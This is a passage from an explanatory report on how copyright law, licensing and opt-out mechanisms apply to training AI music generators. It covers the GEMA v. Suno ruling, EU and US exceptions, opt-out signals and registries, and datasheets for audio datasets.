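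Stim's *License for AI services* requires developers to use an approved attribution company and to send Stim the company's analyses, initially every month, including the ISWC code for each composition. In *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, Stim says that this makes revenues "auditable in real time". Stim should be able to audit them if the reports are complete, but a songwriter would depend on whatever Stim passes on.

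The payment formula also affects who benefits. Water & Music warns that paying per song or per stream could send most of the money to a few large catalogues, and suggests that minimum payments or caps might protect smaller rightsholders. In the invented example, an equal split per track would give 180,000 to a company with 60,000 tracks and 3 to a songwriter with one. Attribution could narrow or widen that gap.

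Venable points out that music royalties already rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules, so a payment system can work without being exact. An attribution formula might therefore be acceptable if musicians trust the people who run it and can challenge a result.

Musicians also don't receive the full amount paid from the pool. If the 300 were for a recording licensed through Symphonic, the account holder would get 240. For "Second Ferry", the account holder would be the label, and Dan's share would depend on his contract. To check his share, he would need the developer's report to the distributor, the distributor's statement to the label and the label's statement to him, all listing the recording under the same ISRC.

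## When the law allows training without permission

If a copyright exception covers the copying, a developer can train on "Second Ferry" without a licence or consent from Ilse, Dan or the label, and does not have to pay them. The exceptions differ between the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The EU exception for commercial developers

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, which the directive defines as automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. An AI developer relying on this exception must have lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only for as long as the analysis requires. The exception does not apply if the rightsholder has expressly refused.

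The EU's top court, the Court of Justice, has yet to decide whether training a generative model counts as text and data mining. In its first case on generative AI, Like Company v. Google, a Hungarian publisher claims that Google used its news articles to train the Gemini models and to answer users' questions. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the judges, recommended that the court decline to answer the questions about training. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He also thought that training was not an "online use", the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers.

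Szpunar (2026) adds in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that the exception generally allows training on protected works. This is the most authoritative statement so far, but it does not bind the judges, who have only begun to deliberate. He also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. If the judges follow his advice in full, they will reject the training questions because the publisher could not show that its articles were in the training data, and the EU will still have no binding answer on whether training is legal.

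Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that, on lawful access, Szpunar would exclude training on obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, and any copying that gets round technical protection. The fan's lyric video of "Second Ferry" falls between lawful and obviously illegal sources. The fan had no right to upload it, but YouTube is not a pirate site, and a developer could easily mistake the video for an authorised one.

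A refusal must be express and made "in an appropriate manner". The directive gives machine-readable means as an example for online material. Szpunar would accept robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a website automated visitors should avoid. He would also accept a refusal in a website's terms of service if current crawlers can reliably understand it.

A valid refusal removes the exception, so the developer needs a licence or must leave the work out. A refusal for either the composition or the recording makes unlicensed training on the track unlawful. If GEMA has validly refused for Ilse, the developer cannot train on the track without a licence, even if the label has not refused. A refusal does not make earlier copying unlawful or affect researchers who rely on a different exception.

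### Scientific research and Kneschke v. LAION

Article 3 of the directive allows research organisations and cultural heritage institutions to copy works for text and data mining in scientific research. They need lawful access to the works. Rightsholders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids the copying is unenforceable. A research organisation must either be non-profit, reinvest its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission. It does not qualify if a company with decisive influence over it gets preferential access to its results.

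The exception covers only copying, so a university could copy "Second Ferry" to study it but could not put the audio online in a public dataset. The compilers of the link lists, by contrast, published no audio.

In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court applied the German version of this exception to images when it dismissed the photographer Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency's website to check whether it matched the description, then included the link and description in a dataset of almost six billion such pairs. The court accepted that building a dataset can be scientific research even before anyone uses it to discover anything. It treated LAION's purpose as non-commercial because LAION published the dataset free of charge, although companies also use the dataset to train commercial models.

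The stock agency's terms prohibited automated collection. The Hamburg judges did not need to decide whether this was a valid refusal, because rightsholders cannot opt out of the research exception, but they suggested that software might now be able to read a refusal in ordinary language. In December 2025 the higher court in Hamburg upheld the dismissal and found that the commercial exception also covered the download. It was stricter about the refusal, requiring Kneschke to show that technology could interpret such terms in 2021, when LAION made the copy, which he had not done.

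On this reasoning, the same sentence in a website's terms could be ineffective against a copy made in 2021 but effective against one made in 2026. This is another reason musicians need to know when a copy was made.

Neither Hamburg court ruled on training a model, and LAION's exception would not cover a company that downloaded songs from its music list.

### GEMA v. Suno

The most important ruling on music so far came on 31 July 2026, when Munich Regional Court I (2026) decided largely for GEMA in its case against Suno. The judgment, which is not final, concerns versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model and six works: "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". GEMA sued over the compositions, not the recordings. GEMA says Suno had not responded to repeated requests to license them (GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music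 creators*).

Both sides agreed that Suno had trained on the songs. Suno said it took them from YouTube between early 2023 and mid-2024. YouTube makes downloading harder by playing each video from a hidden address, generated by a frequently changing algorithm called the rolling cipher. Suno bypassed the cipher, saved the audio and paired it with titles, genres and lyrics from other websites.

Suno admitted the use, so GEMA did not have to prove it. The parties disputed whether the trained model still contained the songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a general style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They ran the same prompt between four and 176 times per song and submitted the output that most clearly resembled the original.

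The judges listened to the originals and the outputs, and read reports by both sides' experts. They found the songs clearly recognisable and concluded that the model had memorised them. In their view, lyrics may influence where the stresses fall, but they leave the melody, chords and tempo open. The matches were too long and complex to be chance, and Suno had not claimed otherwise.

### Suno's objections and the repeated prompts

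Suno argued that its parameters were too small to store even 1% of the training data. This does not help much against a claim about six songs, because the data contained millions of recordings, and a model that stored only 0.01% of two million recordings would still store 200. The six songs are also famous, so they may appear many times in the training data, and models tend to memorise repeated material.

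Suno's better argument was that GEMA had engineered the result by entering the full lyrics and making hundreds of attempts. The court answered that entering the same prompt again does not steer the model, because each run starts from the same parameters and probabilities. That is correct, but repetition gave GEMA more outputs to choose from. If a model closely copies a song once in 100 outputs, someone who generates 352 outputs will probably get a close copy.

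The prompt counts show how much this matters for each song. Suno makes two outputs per prompt. The last column assumes, for illustration, that one output in 100 is a close copy and that outputs are independent.

| Song | Identical prompts | Outputs | Chance of at least one close copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | 352 | 97% |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | 248 | 92% |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | 28 | 25% |
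| "Forever Young" | 12 | 24 | 21% |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | 16 | 15% |
| "Mambo No. 5" refrain | 4 | 8 | 8% |

The evidence for the first two songs is consistent with a model that copies them only rarely. But if the model copied the other four at a rate of one in 100, GEMA would have had about one chance in 1,700 of finding a copy of all four, so the model probably reproduced at least some of them much more often.

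Even a rare copy can be evidence of memorisation, since a model that had not learned a long melody would be very unlikely to produce it in 352 attempts. The number of attempts matters more for judging whether ordinary users would receive infringing songs, and so how serious the infringement is. GEMA said that its other outputs for these songs infringed too. A count of the outputs that resembled the originals would have been more informative than one selected output per song.

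The court also reasoned that the model's core is deterministic and that randomness enters only when the system selects from the probabilities the model has calculated. This is true of any such model, including one that never trained on the songs, so it does not show that the model stores the songs.

It would have helped if GEMA or a neutral expert had run a control experiment, entering the lyrics of comparable songs that were not in Suno's data. If the outputs had resembled those songs just as closely, the lyrics would be a better explanation than memorisation. The court refused Suno's request for an expert on whether the model stored the songs, partly because it considered what counts as a copy a legal question. It also said that Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation for the outputs. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training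 Infringing*, expects the treatment of the prompts to be a focus on appeal.

### Why the exception did not protect Suno

The court divided the process into preparation, training and later use. During preparation, a developer extracts works and converts them into training data. According to Morrison Foerster, the court accepted that the EU exception covers this copying, because it only prepares the works for analysis. The exception does not cover works that remain in the finished model, since keeping a song in reproducible form serves no further analysis. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because memorisation harms rightsholders and the exception gives them no payment.

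As a separate ground, the court found that Suno lacked lawful access. People may stream a song on YouTube, but that does not allow them to get round the cipher to download it. Szpunar took a similar view of technical protection in his opinion three months later.

Both grounds matter only if the model contains a copy. Suno trained in the United States, so German copyright law applied to the model on servers in Germany and to the outputs there, but not to the original downloads. If an appeal court decided that the parameters were not a copy, it could find the model lawful without relying on the exception. GEMA would still have its claims over the outputs and the US training.

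The ruling does not settle the effect of GEMA's refusal, because neither of its grounds depends on that refusal. GEMA had published the refusal in the legal notice on its website, but Suno objected that the notice was not machine-readable and that nobody collecting songs from YouTube would see it. GEMA also relied on YouTube's robots.txt file, terms of service and cipher. Suno replied that YouTube only holds a licence and cannot refuse on songwriters' behalf. The two sides also disagreed about who must prove whether a refusal existed. Ilse depends on the same notice, so she cannot be sure that it would stop a developer that obtained "Second Ferry" lawfully.

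Suno also argued that publishing a summary of its training data under the EU's AI Act would satisfy its copyright obligations. The court held that the Act creates no new exception and that disclosing the use of a song does not replace permission.

The judges held Suno, not its users, responsible for the outputs, because the company had chosen the training data and caused the memorisation. They also found that offering the model to the public was itself an infringement.

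### The American part of the ruling

GEMA also asked the court to stop Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States. German law allows a collecting society to bring all its claims against one infringer in one court, and the judges applied this rule to infringements abroad. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno*, another law firm's analysis, calls the decision the first European ruling that training entirely outside the EU can lead to liability in Germany. An independent label or a songwriter like Dan could not use this rule, which applies only to collecting societies.

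The judges assessed the US copying under US law and rejected Suno's fair use defence. Morrison Foerster reports that they relied mainly on the model's ability to generate songs substantially similar to the originals and also considered how Suno had obtained its copies. US courts are not bound by a German court's reading of fair use. It is uncertain whether GEMA could enforce that part of the order in the United States.

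### What Suno must tell GEMA

The court ordered Suno to give GEMA an organised list showing the number and extent of its uses of four of the songs, and the revenue from them. The list must cover the storage of songs in the model, the offering of the service and the outputs in Germany, starting from 1 July 2023. The order does not require Suno to reveal what else it trained on, or to publish anything. GEMA can enforce the order before the judgment becomes final if it provides €70,000 as security.

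The two songs outside this order are "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". Each has three writers, one of whom did not sign an agreement with GEMA for the case. Under German law a single co-writer can demand that an infringement stop, but all of the co-writers must agree to grant exclusive rights. GEMA therefore obtained an injunction for these songs and did not ask for information or damages. "Second Ferry" has the same problem, since Ilse belongs to GEMA and Dan does not.

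GEMA had also asked the writers in the case to sign supplementary agreements covering AI training and outputs. The court based GEMA's right to sue on those agreements and on later authorisations, so it did not have to decide whether the ordinary membership contract already includes AI rights.

### Whether a model contains its training songs

GEMA had won a similar case against OpenAI in November 2025, over the lyrics of nine German songs. According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the court found that the models had memorised the lyrics and held that liability for the output does not shift to users who enter simple prompts. OpenAI has appealed.

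Memorisation is easier to prove for lyrics because anyone can compare the words on a page. In the Suno case, the judges had to decide by ear, with help from the hired experts, whether a different arrangement contained the same composition. The Suno ruling also included the finding on lawful access and addressed the claim under US law. The same chamber decided both cases, so the second ruling is not independent support for the first.

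Other lawyers and courts disagree with the Munich judges. According to Pinsent Masons, some copyright experts argue that a model holds only scattered information, which it assembles in response to a prompt. The judges compared the model to an MP3, which discards detail but is still a copy. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a model's output can vary while an MP3 plays the same song every time.

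*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright law blog, proposes that the law should recognize a copy only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. For Suno, the result would depend on whether pasting in the lyrics of an existing song is normal use. GEMA said this was common among Suno's users, while Suno said it broke the terms of service. Suno also said it now filters out copyrighted lyrics, which would make the songs harder to extract but would not remove them from the model.

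In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in Getty Images v. Stability AI that an image generator's parameters were not an infringing copy, because they had never stored Getty's photographs. Herzog's *Recent Developments in IP Case Law on Generative AI (6th Update)* (2025) contrasts this with the German view that a model can be a "fixation" of a work. Until a higher court settles the matter, distributing the same parameters could be lawful in London but unlawful in Munich.

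### Fair use in the United States

US law has no specific exception for data mining. Courts weigh four factors to decide whether unlicensed copying is fair use, and no single factor is decisive. In June 2025, two federal judges in California applied these factors to Anthropic's and Meta's use of books to train language models. Suno relied on both decisions in its Munich case.

| Factor | Bartz v. Anthropic | Kadrey v. Meta | Suno's argument in Munich |
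|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose: does the use do something new, or replace the original? | Supports training, but not a library of pirated books | Supports Meta | Training extracts style and structure, and does not offer the originals for listening |
| Nature: is the work creative or factual? | Against Anthropic | Against Meta | The songs had already been published |
| Amount: did the developer copy more than it needed? | Supports training, but not the pirated library | Supports Meta | The copying was appropriate to the purpose |
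| Market: does the use harm the value of the work? | Supports training, but not the pirated library | Supports Meta, for lack of evidence | GEMA had not shown that people listened to generated songs instead of the originals |

The judges disagreed about whether to assess the downloading of pirated books separately from training on them. In the Anthropic case, Judge William Alsup treated acquiring pirated books as a separate use and found that it was not fair, even though training was. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. Judge Vince Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they served. Under Alsup's approach, Suno's copying from YouTube could be unlawful even if training on the songs was fair.

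Judges Chhabria and Alsup also disagreed about harm to the market. Chhabria thought that a model could harm authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if none of them copied a particular book. He ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of this, but said that developers would often lose if plaintiffs presented better evidence. Alsup rejected the theory and compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. Under Chhabria's theory, a generated song that infringes nothing could still count as market harm. This would matter greatly for recordings, because US law allows imitation of a recording's sound.

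The two cases differ from Suno's in the evidence of copying in the outputs. The writers suing Anthropic did not claim that its service had given users copies of their books, and Meta's model could reproduce only short fragments. The Munich judges relied on this difference when they rejected Suno's defence. The comparison is imperfect because GEMA supplied the lyrics itself, but a US court might find it harder to describe the training as mere analysis if it heard outputs as close to the original songs as GEMA's were.

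The U.S. Copyright Office had published a pre-publication report on generative AI training in May 2025, which does not bind courts. It expected some training to be fair use and some not. It said that commercial use of huge collections to produce competing works, especially after illegal access, "goes beyond established fair use boundaries". The Office accepted the theory of market flooding. It also thought that lost licensing income could count as harm where a market for training licences exists or is likely to develop. Both judges refused to count lost fees for training. The Office's position would help Universal and Sony, which cite Suno's licensing deals against its fair use defence.

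Fair use also explains why the United States has no opt-out. A rightsholder's objection does not make fair copying unlawful, and a developer whose copying is unfair needed permission from the start, whether or not anyone objected. The Copyright Office opposed introducing an opt-out because owners would have to act to keep a right they already have. Dan could put a refusal on every page that carries "Second Ferry", and it might support a claim for breach of a website's terms, but copyright law would give it no separate effect.

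US law has separate rules against bypassing technical protection. Suno argues that these rules forbid bypassing controls on access, while the rolling cipher only restricts copying of videos that anyone can already watch. If a US court agreed, Suno might not have broken these rules. The Munich court's reading of the EU's lawful access condition does not allow this distinction between access and copying.

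### The United Kingdom

UK law lets people with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception that would have covered commercial training, with an opt-out similar to the EU's. Musicians and other artists campaigned against it, and more than 1,000 musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest. Parliament then required the government to report on copyright and AI by March 2026. In that report, the government said an exception with an opt-out was no longer its preferred option, but did not commit to a replacement.

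A company that copies "Second Ferry" in London to train a commercial model therefore probably needs a licence. It could instead train the model abroad. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the UK, and the ruling on parameters then let Stability offer the model there. Getty has permission to appeal. If the ruling stands, UK musicians who object to training will need to know whether a developer copied their work and where.

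## How an opt-out is signalled for a song

In the EU, a rightsholder who wants to keep a song out of commercial training has to refuse in a way that developers can detect. Suppose the small label offers "Second Ferry" as an MP3 on its own website and says there that the song may not be used for training. The fans' lyric video and sped-up copy are on YouTube, where the label cannot edit the pages or the instructions for crawlers, the programs that visit websites and copy what they find.

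A label can attach an opt-out to an online location, such as its website, or to the recording itself. A crawler can read a location's opt-out before copying anything, but that opt-out covers only that location. An opt-out attached to the recording could also cover copies on YouTube, but a developer usually has to download a file before checking for one.

| Signal | Who writes it | When a developer can read it | Effect on the fans' copies |
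|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Website operator | Before downloading | None, because YouTube writes its own file |
| TDM Reservation Protocol | Website operator | Before or during the download | None |
| Metadata inside the file | Whoever makes the file | After downloading | Lost on upload |
| List of refused ISRCs | Label | After downloading, if the file has its code | None, because the copies have no code |
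| Fingerprint registry | Any rightsholder | After downloading | Probably catches the lyric video, may miss the sped-up copy |
| Letter or public declaration | Rightsholder | When the developer's staff see it | Covers them on paper, but does not help anyone find them |
| YouTube's training setting | Uploader | Before downloading | Depends on the fan and on YouTube's own matching |

### Refusals attached to a website

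The oldest method is the robots.txt file, in which a website's operator lists crawlers by name and the folders each should avoid. The label could use it to ask crawlers to stay out of the folder that holds its MP3s. A crawler that follows the convention reads this file first, but compliance is voluntary. A workshop report from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, describes considerable differences in how AI crawlers treat the file.

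The label also has to know the name of every training crawler, and a company that starts crawling next month will not be on its list. It could block all crawlers, but its site would then largely drop out of search results. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced plans to support a common signal against training (Cooper, 2026, *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*). Under the proposal by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a site operator would address an entry in robots.txt to a purpose, such as AI training, instead of to a named crawler. One entry would cover every company that supports the scheme.

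An IETF working group has been developing a more general system for almost two years. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define a short code, "train-ai=n", for refusing training. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe how to put such codes in robots.txt or in the headers a server sends with a file. The group planned to submit both documents for approval in August 2026, but the main sections of the vocabulary still lack consensus, according to its August draft.

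Under that draft, if two statements about the same file conflict, the stricter one applies. If a label types a capital letter in the code, software cannot parse the statement and treats the label's preference as unknown. The draft does not recommend what a developer should do in that case. The category covers training models that generate synthetic content, so it would probably not stop someone from using a singer's recordings to train a speaker-recognition system. Keller and Thomson also let the recipient decide whether to comply. The working group's charter, on the page *AI Preferences (aipref)*, excludes enforcement, registries and the auditing of training.

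French publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol, or TDMRep, with the EU exception in mind, through a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium. A website operator reserves rights by publishing a small file or adding a header or page tag, which can also link to licence terms. The think tank Open Future reports limited uptake, mainly among news publishers close to the project, in its answers to a European Commission survey, *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026).

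All these methods would protect the MP3 on the label's website from crawlers that obey them, but they would not protect the lyric video on YouTube. YouTube decides what its robots.txt contains, and a program that saves audio from a YouTube link usually requests the video directly without reading that file. Headers are also lost when a developer saves only the audio.

### YouTube's setting and other platforms' terms

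In December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets uploaders allow other companies to train AI on their videos. It is off by default, and an uploader can allow every company or choose from a list. YouTube also requires permission from rightsholders it detects through Content ID, its fingerprinting system. If the label's distributor has registered "Second Ferry" there, the fan alone cannot open the lyric video to training.

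The YouTube setting works as an opt-in for companies that respect it, so a label does not have to do anything to opt out. But it does not restrict Google's own training, and a developer that rips audio from YouTube can ignore it.

Other platforms rely on their terms of service. Spotify's user guidelines forbid using its content to train AI models. Ercoli (2025) lists TikTok among the services whose terms prohibit machine learning on their data. A dispute began in 2025 when musicians noticed a clause, added to SoundCloud's terms in 2024, that let the company use uploads to train AI. SoundCloud then promised to get opt-in consent before training generators that imitate an artist's music, voice or likeness.

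These terms help a musician only if the platform enforces them, and musicians usually cannot tell whether it does. Anyone who uploads "Second Ferry" to several services also agrees to different terms on each, and the companies can change those terms.

### Refusals attached to the recording

An audio file can include its title, owner and ISRC. C2PA, an industry standard for signed records of a file's origin, also lets creators state whether others may mine or train on the file. A crawler that downloads a label's MP3 also gets this information, in a form software can read.

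Most file conversions destroy an opt-out stored in a song's metadata. YouTube converts every upload to its own formats. A fan who makes a lyric video exports a new file, so the label's metadata is lost before the upload. The developer's own software may also drop any remaining metadata when it converts the audio for training. Open Future therefore considers C2PA useful for files that stay within managed channels but insufficient for collection across the web. An early IETF draft, *Content Usage Preferences* (2025), also states that each file type, including audio, needs its own method of embedding preferences.

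The label could instead give developers a list of ISRCs for the recordings they are not allowed to use. This would work well for a developer that receives catalogues from distributors, since those files come with codes. It would not help with fans' uploads, which have no codes.

A fingerprint registry is meant to solve this problem. A rightsholder computes a code from the sound of the recording and enters it in a public registry with an opt-out. A developer computes codes for the files it has collected, looks them up and removes any files that match. The label would need only one entry for "Second Ferry", wherever copies appear, and could change its decision by editing that entry.

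A feasibility study for the European Commission, published in July 2026, recommends the International Standard Content Code (ISCC) for this purpose. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *TDM registry*, the ISCC combines several codes computed from the file's description, its content and its exact bytes. According to the post, the content code is robust to compression, cropping and small edits, and a registry could store ISRCs alongside these codes so that labels could keep the identifiers they use.

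As with other fingerprints, the lyric video should match and the sped-up copy might not. The registry could accept looser matches, but some would be false. Suppose it holds 10 million recordings, each with a 64-bit code, and that unrelated songs have random codes. If the registry accepts codes that differ in up to eight bits, about one song in 360 will match an unrelated entry. If it accepts up to 12, a song will match about two unrelated entries on average. A working registry would therefore need longer codes or a second check, and might still miss altered copies.

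Matching by sound also protects the composition poorly. Ilse's refusal through GEMA applies to every version of the song, but a developer that looked up a cover would find the refusal only if someone had also registered that recording and linked it to the ISWC.

Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* notes that the registry would not decide who owns a song. In a survey by the Council of the EU, some respondents were unsure who has the authority to opt out. A registry with one yes-or-no field per song could not record that the label agrees to training but Dan does not.

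The developer can also look up a song only after copying it, because it needs the copy to compute the code. The Commission's study describes a separate check that a crawler could make before downloading, to see whether a website has opted out. That would work for the label's site, but the label could not use it to opt YouTube out.

### Letters and plain-language refusals

Large rightsholders often opt out all the music they control at once. Sacem, the French collecting society, declared in October 2023 that developers needed its authorisation to mine its members' works. In May 2024 Sony Music published a similar declaration and sent letters to more than 700 AI companies and streaming services. In the letters, it also asked whether they had already used its music.

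Such a declaration is not limited to one website, so it can apply to a fan's copy as well as the official release. A dated letter is also good evidence that the company knew about the refusal. But the letter goes to the company's lawyers, not its crawler, so someone at the company has to turn "all Sony Music recordings" into a filter that recognises them. Even a willing company may be unable to do this without a catalogue and fingerprints. The small label could send the same letter, but it would have to find the addresses of hundreds of companies and could not notify those that do not exist yet.

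Rightsholders and developers disagree about whether a refusal in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. Courts have not settled the question, although one Hamburg court thought the answer could depend on the technology available when the developer made the copy. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, describes the problem as moving from "machine-readable" to "machine-actionable" refusals. Software can easily read the sentence "No part of this site may be used for AI training", but to act on it, a crawler must find it, recognise it as a refusal and work out which files it covers.

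Rightsholders can fairly reply that AI companies sell models that can read a site's terms. The cost would be modest, since a crawler needs to read them once per site, not once per page. If it visited five million sites, each with terms 5,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, it would read 25 billion tokens. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small language model, that would cost $2,500.

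Developers have a stronger argument that opt-outs written in ordinary language can be ambiguous. Some terms prohibit "automated access" to stop bots from overloading a site, and it is unclear whether that wording also reserves rights against training. Terms can also contradict robots.txt. A standard code avoids both problems, but a small label is more likely to write a sentence on its website than to learn the code. Even software that understood ordinary language perfectly would miss the opt-out for the lyric video, because the label's sentence does not appear on the fan's page.

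### The search for an agreed EU list

The EU's intellectual property office, the EUIPO, published a study of these methods in May 2025. Researchers at the University of Turin carried it out, using desk research and interviews with 30 experts, according to slides by Temmink (2025). They found no single solution that suited everyone (EUIPO, 2025). CADE's *EUIPO study highlights legal gaps and policy needs* reports that they recommended linked databases in which rightsholders could register refusals.

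A shared method for signalling opt-outs matters more now because the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for detecting and respecting them. A generator that only makes music may not fall into this category. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, promise to use crawlers that follow robots.txt and to respect other protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that stakeholders have generally agreed on in an EU process. They also promise to publish information about their crawlers and let rightsholders receive automatic updates.

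The code's promise covers only web crawling by the company or on its behalf. If the company obtains music that somebody else scraped, copyright law still applies but the promise does not. It is also unclear whether a stream-ripping program that works through a list of YouTube links counts as a web crawler.

The Commission ran a survey from December 2025 to January 2026 on seven candidates besides robots.txt for the list of agreed protocols. Open Future's answers suggest that musicians could rely on them very little. The ai.txt file and the Do Not Train registry, both from the company Spawning, did not appear to be maintained. TDM.ai, which uses ISCC codes, was not yet in active use, and JPEG Trust was designed for images.

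Participants disagreed at a Commission workshop on 2 June 2026. De Champris (2026), in *Copyright & AI*, published by a technology industry association, reports that the Commission then delayed a second workshop. De Champris finds none of the seven protocols fit for purpose and argues that the Commission should leave the matter to bodies such as the IETF. De Champris objects to metadata in individual files because people can alter it, platforms routinely strip it, and it does not reliably show who owns the work, and also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

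CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, defends embedded metadata in its feedback to the Commission's AI Office. It points out that news and stock photographs have carried rights information this way for more than 20 years, and wants the Commission to accept embedded metadata alongside website signals. The argument is reasonable for agencies that deliver files directly to customers, but weaker for music because so many copies pass through platforms that convert them.

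The Commission had planned to publish its list after the workshops and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to a new Commission consultation on copyright, noted that there was still no agreed standard in October 2026. The IETF could provide one. The code's commitment extends to later versions of robots.txt if the IETF shows that they are workable, and Illyes and Thomson's draft would update the existing robots.txt standard. If the IETF approves the draft, the code could therefore cover "train-ai=n" without a separate agreement in Brussels.

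The registry is also at the proposal stage. According to Preiss (2026), in *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*, the feasibility study recommends testing a central search tool connected to industry or national bodies that would handle registrations. GEMA could hold entries for its members' compositions, and a label body could hold those for recordings. Registration would have to remain optional because the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, bars countries from requiring authors to register to enjoy their rights. The European Commission promises to respect this rule in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026).

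Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, say that the technology already works. They helped build CommonsDB, a public registry with more than 6.6 million ISCC-based declarations, and propose that the EUIPO certify and connect many such registries. Posth works for Liccium, the company behind TDM.ai, so he has an interest in the approach. CommonsDB covers public-domain and openly licensed works, which developers are glad to find, so it doesn't show that they would search a registry for works they must leave out.

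### Whether opt-outs work at scale

The main argument for an opt-out system is that nobody could negotiate a licence for every work on the web, while rightsholders who strongly object can come forward themselves. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy paper funded by Meta, argues that the EU's opt-out lets developers obtain data without licensing each item and still gives creators control. Biga adds that this works only if refusals are standardised and machine-readable. At present they are not, so the argument applies to a system that the EU has not yet built.

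Creators have mostly been unconvinced by opt-outs. When the UK government proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, 88% of 10,112 online respondents wanted licensing in all cases and 3% chose the government's proposal, according to MLex's *UK AI copyright consultation shows vast majority want licenses in all cases* (2025). Respondents were self-selected, so these figures do not measure public opinion, but they show how strongly organised creators objected. A study for the European Parliament also found the EU's opt-out ill-suited to AI training, as Jones Day's *European Parliament's New Study on Generative AI and Copyright* reports.

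One reason is the work involved. DISCO-10M, the list of YouTube links, has almost six videos per song, so an artist with 50 songs could have to deal with about 300 pages, most of them controlled by someone else. A registry would reduce this to 50 entries, and a collecting society can opt out for all its members, as GEMA has. Dan, who belongs to no society, would still have to learn that the registry exists and fill in its form.

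*Improving music metadata* (2026), a journal article, warns that the music industry's opt-outs also give AI developers well-organised information about songs and their owners, which strengthens the companies that already hold the most data. It proposes a public EU repository that combines opt-outs with rights information, so that others could use the data too. The repository would also help developers find out whom to pay.

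Timing is a harder problem, since a late refusal does not change a model that a developer has already trained. Defenders can answer that developers replace their models often and could check their stored audio against a registry before training each new one. A late refusal would then apply to the next model, but only if the developer repeats the check and does not train the new model on the old one's output.

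Even then the label would have little evidence that anyone had obeyed. Its web server's log might show that a named crawler read robots.txt and then downloaded the MP3 anyway. The label could not use the log to identify a crawler that pretends to be an ordinary browser, and it has no log for YouTube. A registry could record which companies looked up which codes, which would be useful evidence that a company had checked but not that it then deleted the song. If a company downloaded the whole registry and searched it privately, the registry could not record which codes it looked up.

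The main objection in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from STM, an association of academic publishers, is that the registry would be expensive to build and maintain without resolving doubts about whether AI companies will comply. Supporters could reply that it would at least take away an excuse. A developer that finds no refusal on a fan's YouTube page can plausibly say it did not know the label objected, but this would be much harder to believe if a free lookup would have identified the recording. The label would still have to find out that the developer had used the song.

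## How audio datasets are documented

The label behind "Second Ferry" could try to find out whether a developer used the song by reading what dataset compilers and developers have written about their data. Compilers can fill in a standard form called a datasheet. Developers usually describe their training data in a technical report or a model card, a short document released with the model. Unless a law requires disclosure, developers decide how much to include.

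### What a datasheet covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of its characteristics and test results. It lists questions, in seven groups, that dataset compilers should read before collecting any data and answer as they work. The wording discourages yes-or-no answers. A compiler who reports that people consented should also describe how, reproduce the exact text they agreed to, and say whether they can withdraw.

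Agnew and colleagues extended the form to audio, building partly on *Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023). The middle column gives examples of the general questions, and the last column gives examples of their additions.

| Group | General question | Audio question |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, and who paid for it? | Is it for generating, classifying or separating sound? |
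| Composition | Does it contain the data or only link to it? | Did the songs already exist, or did musicians record them for the dataset? How many speakers and languages are there? |
| Collection | Did people know about the collection and consent to it? | Did the compilers strip the audio from video? What did they tell contributors about future uses? |
| Processing | Did the compilers keep the raw data? | Who or what transcribed the lyrics, and how accurately? |
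| Uses | Which tasks is it suitable for? | Do the musicians and speakers know how people have used it? |
| Distribution | Who will receive it, and on what terms? | Do the people who made the recordings know that others will receive them? |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors? | Can an artist who finds their work ask for its removal? |

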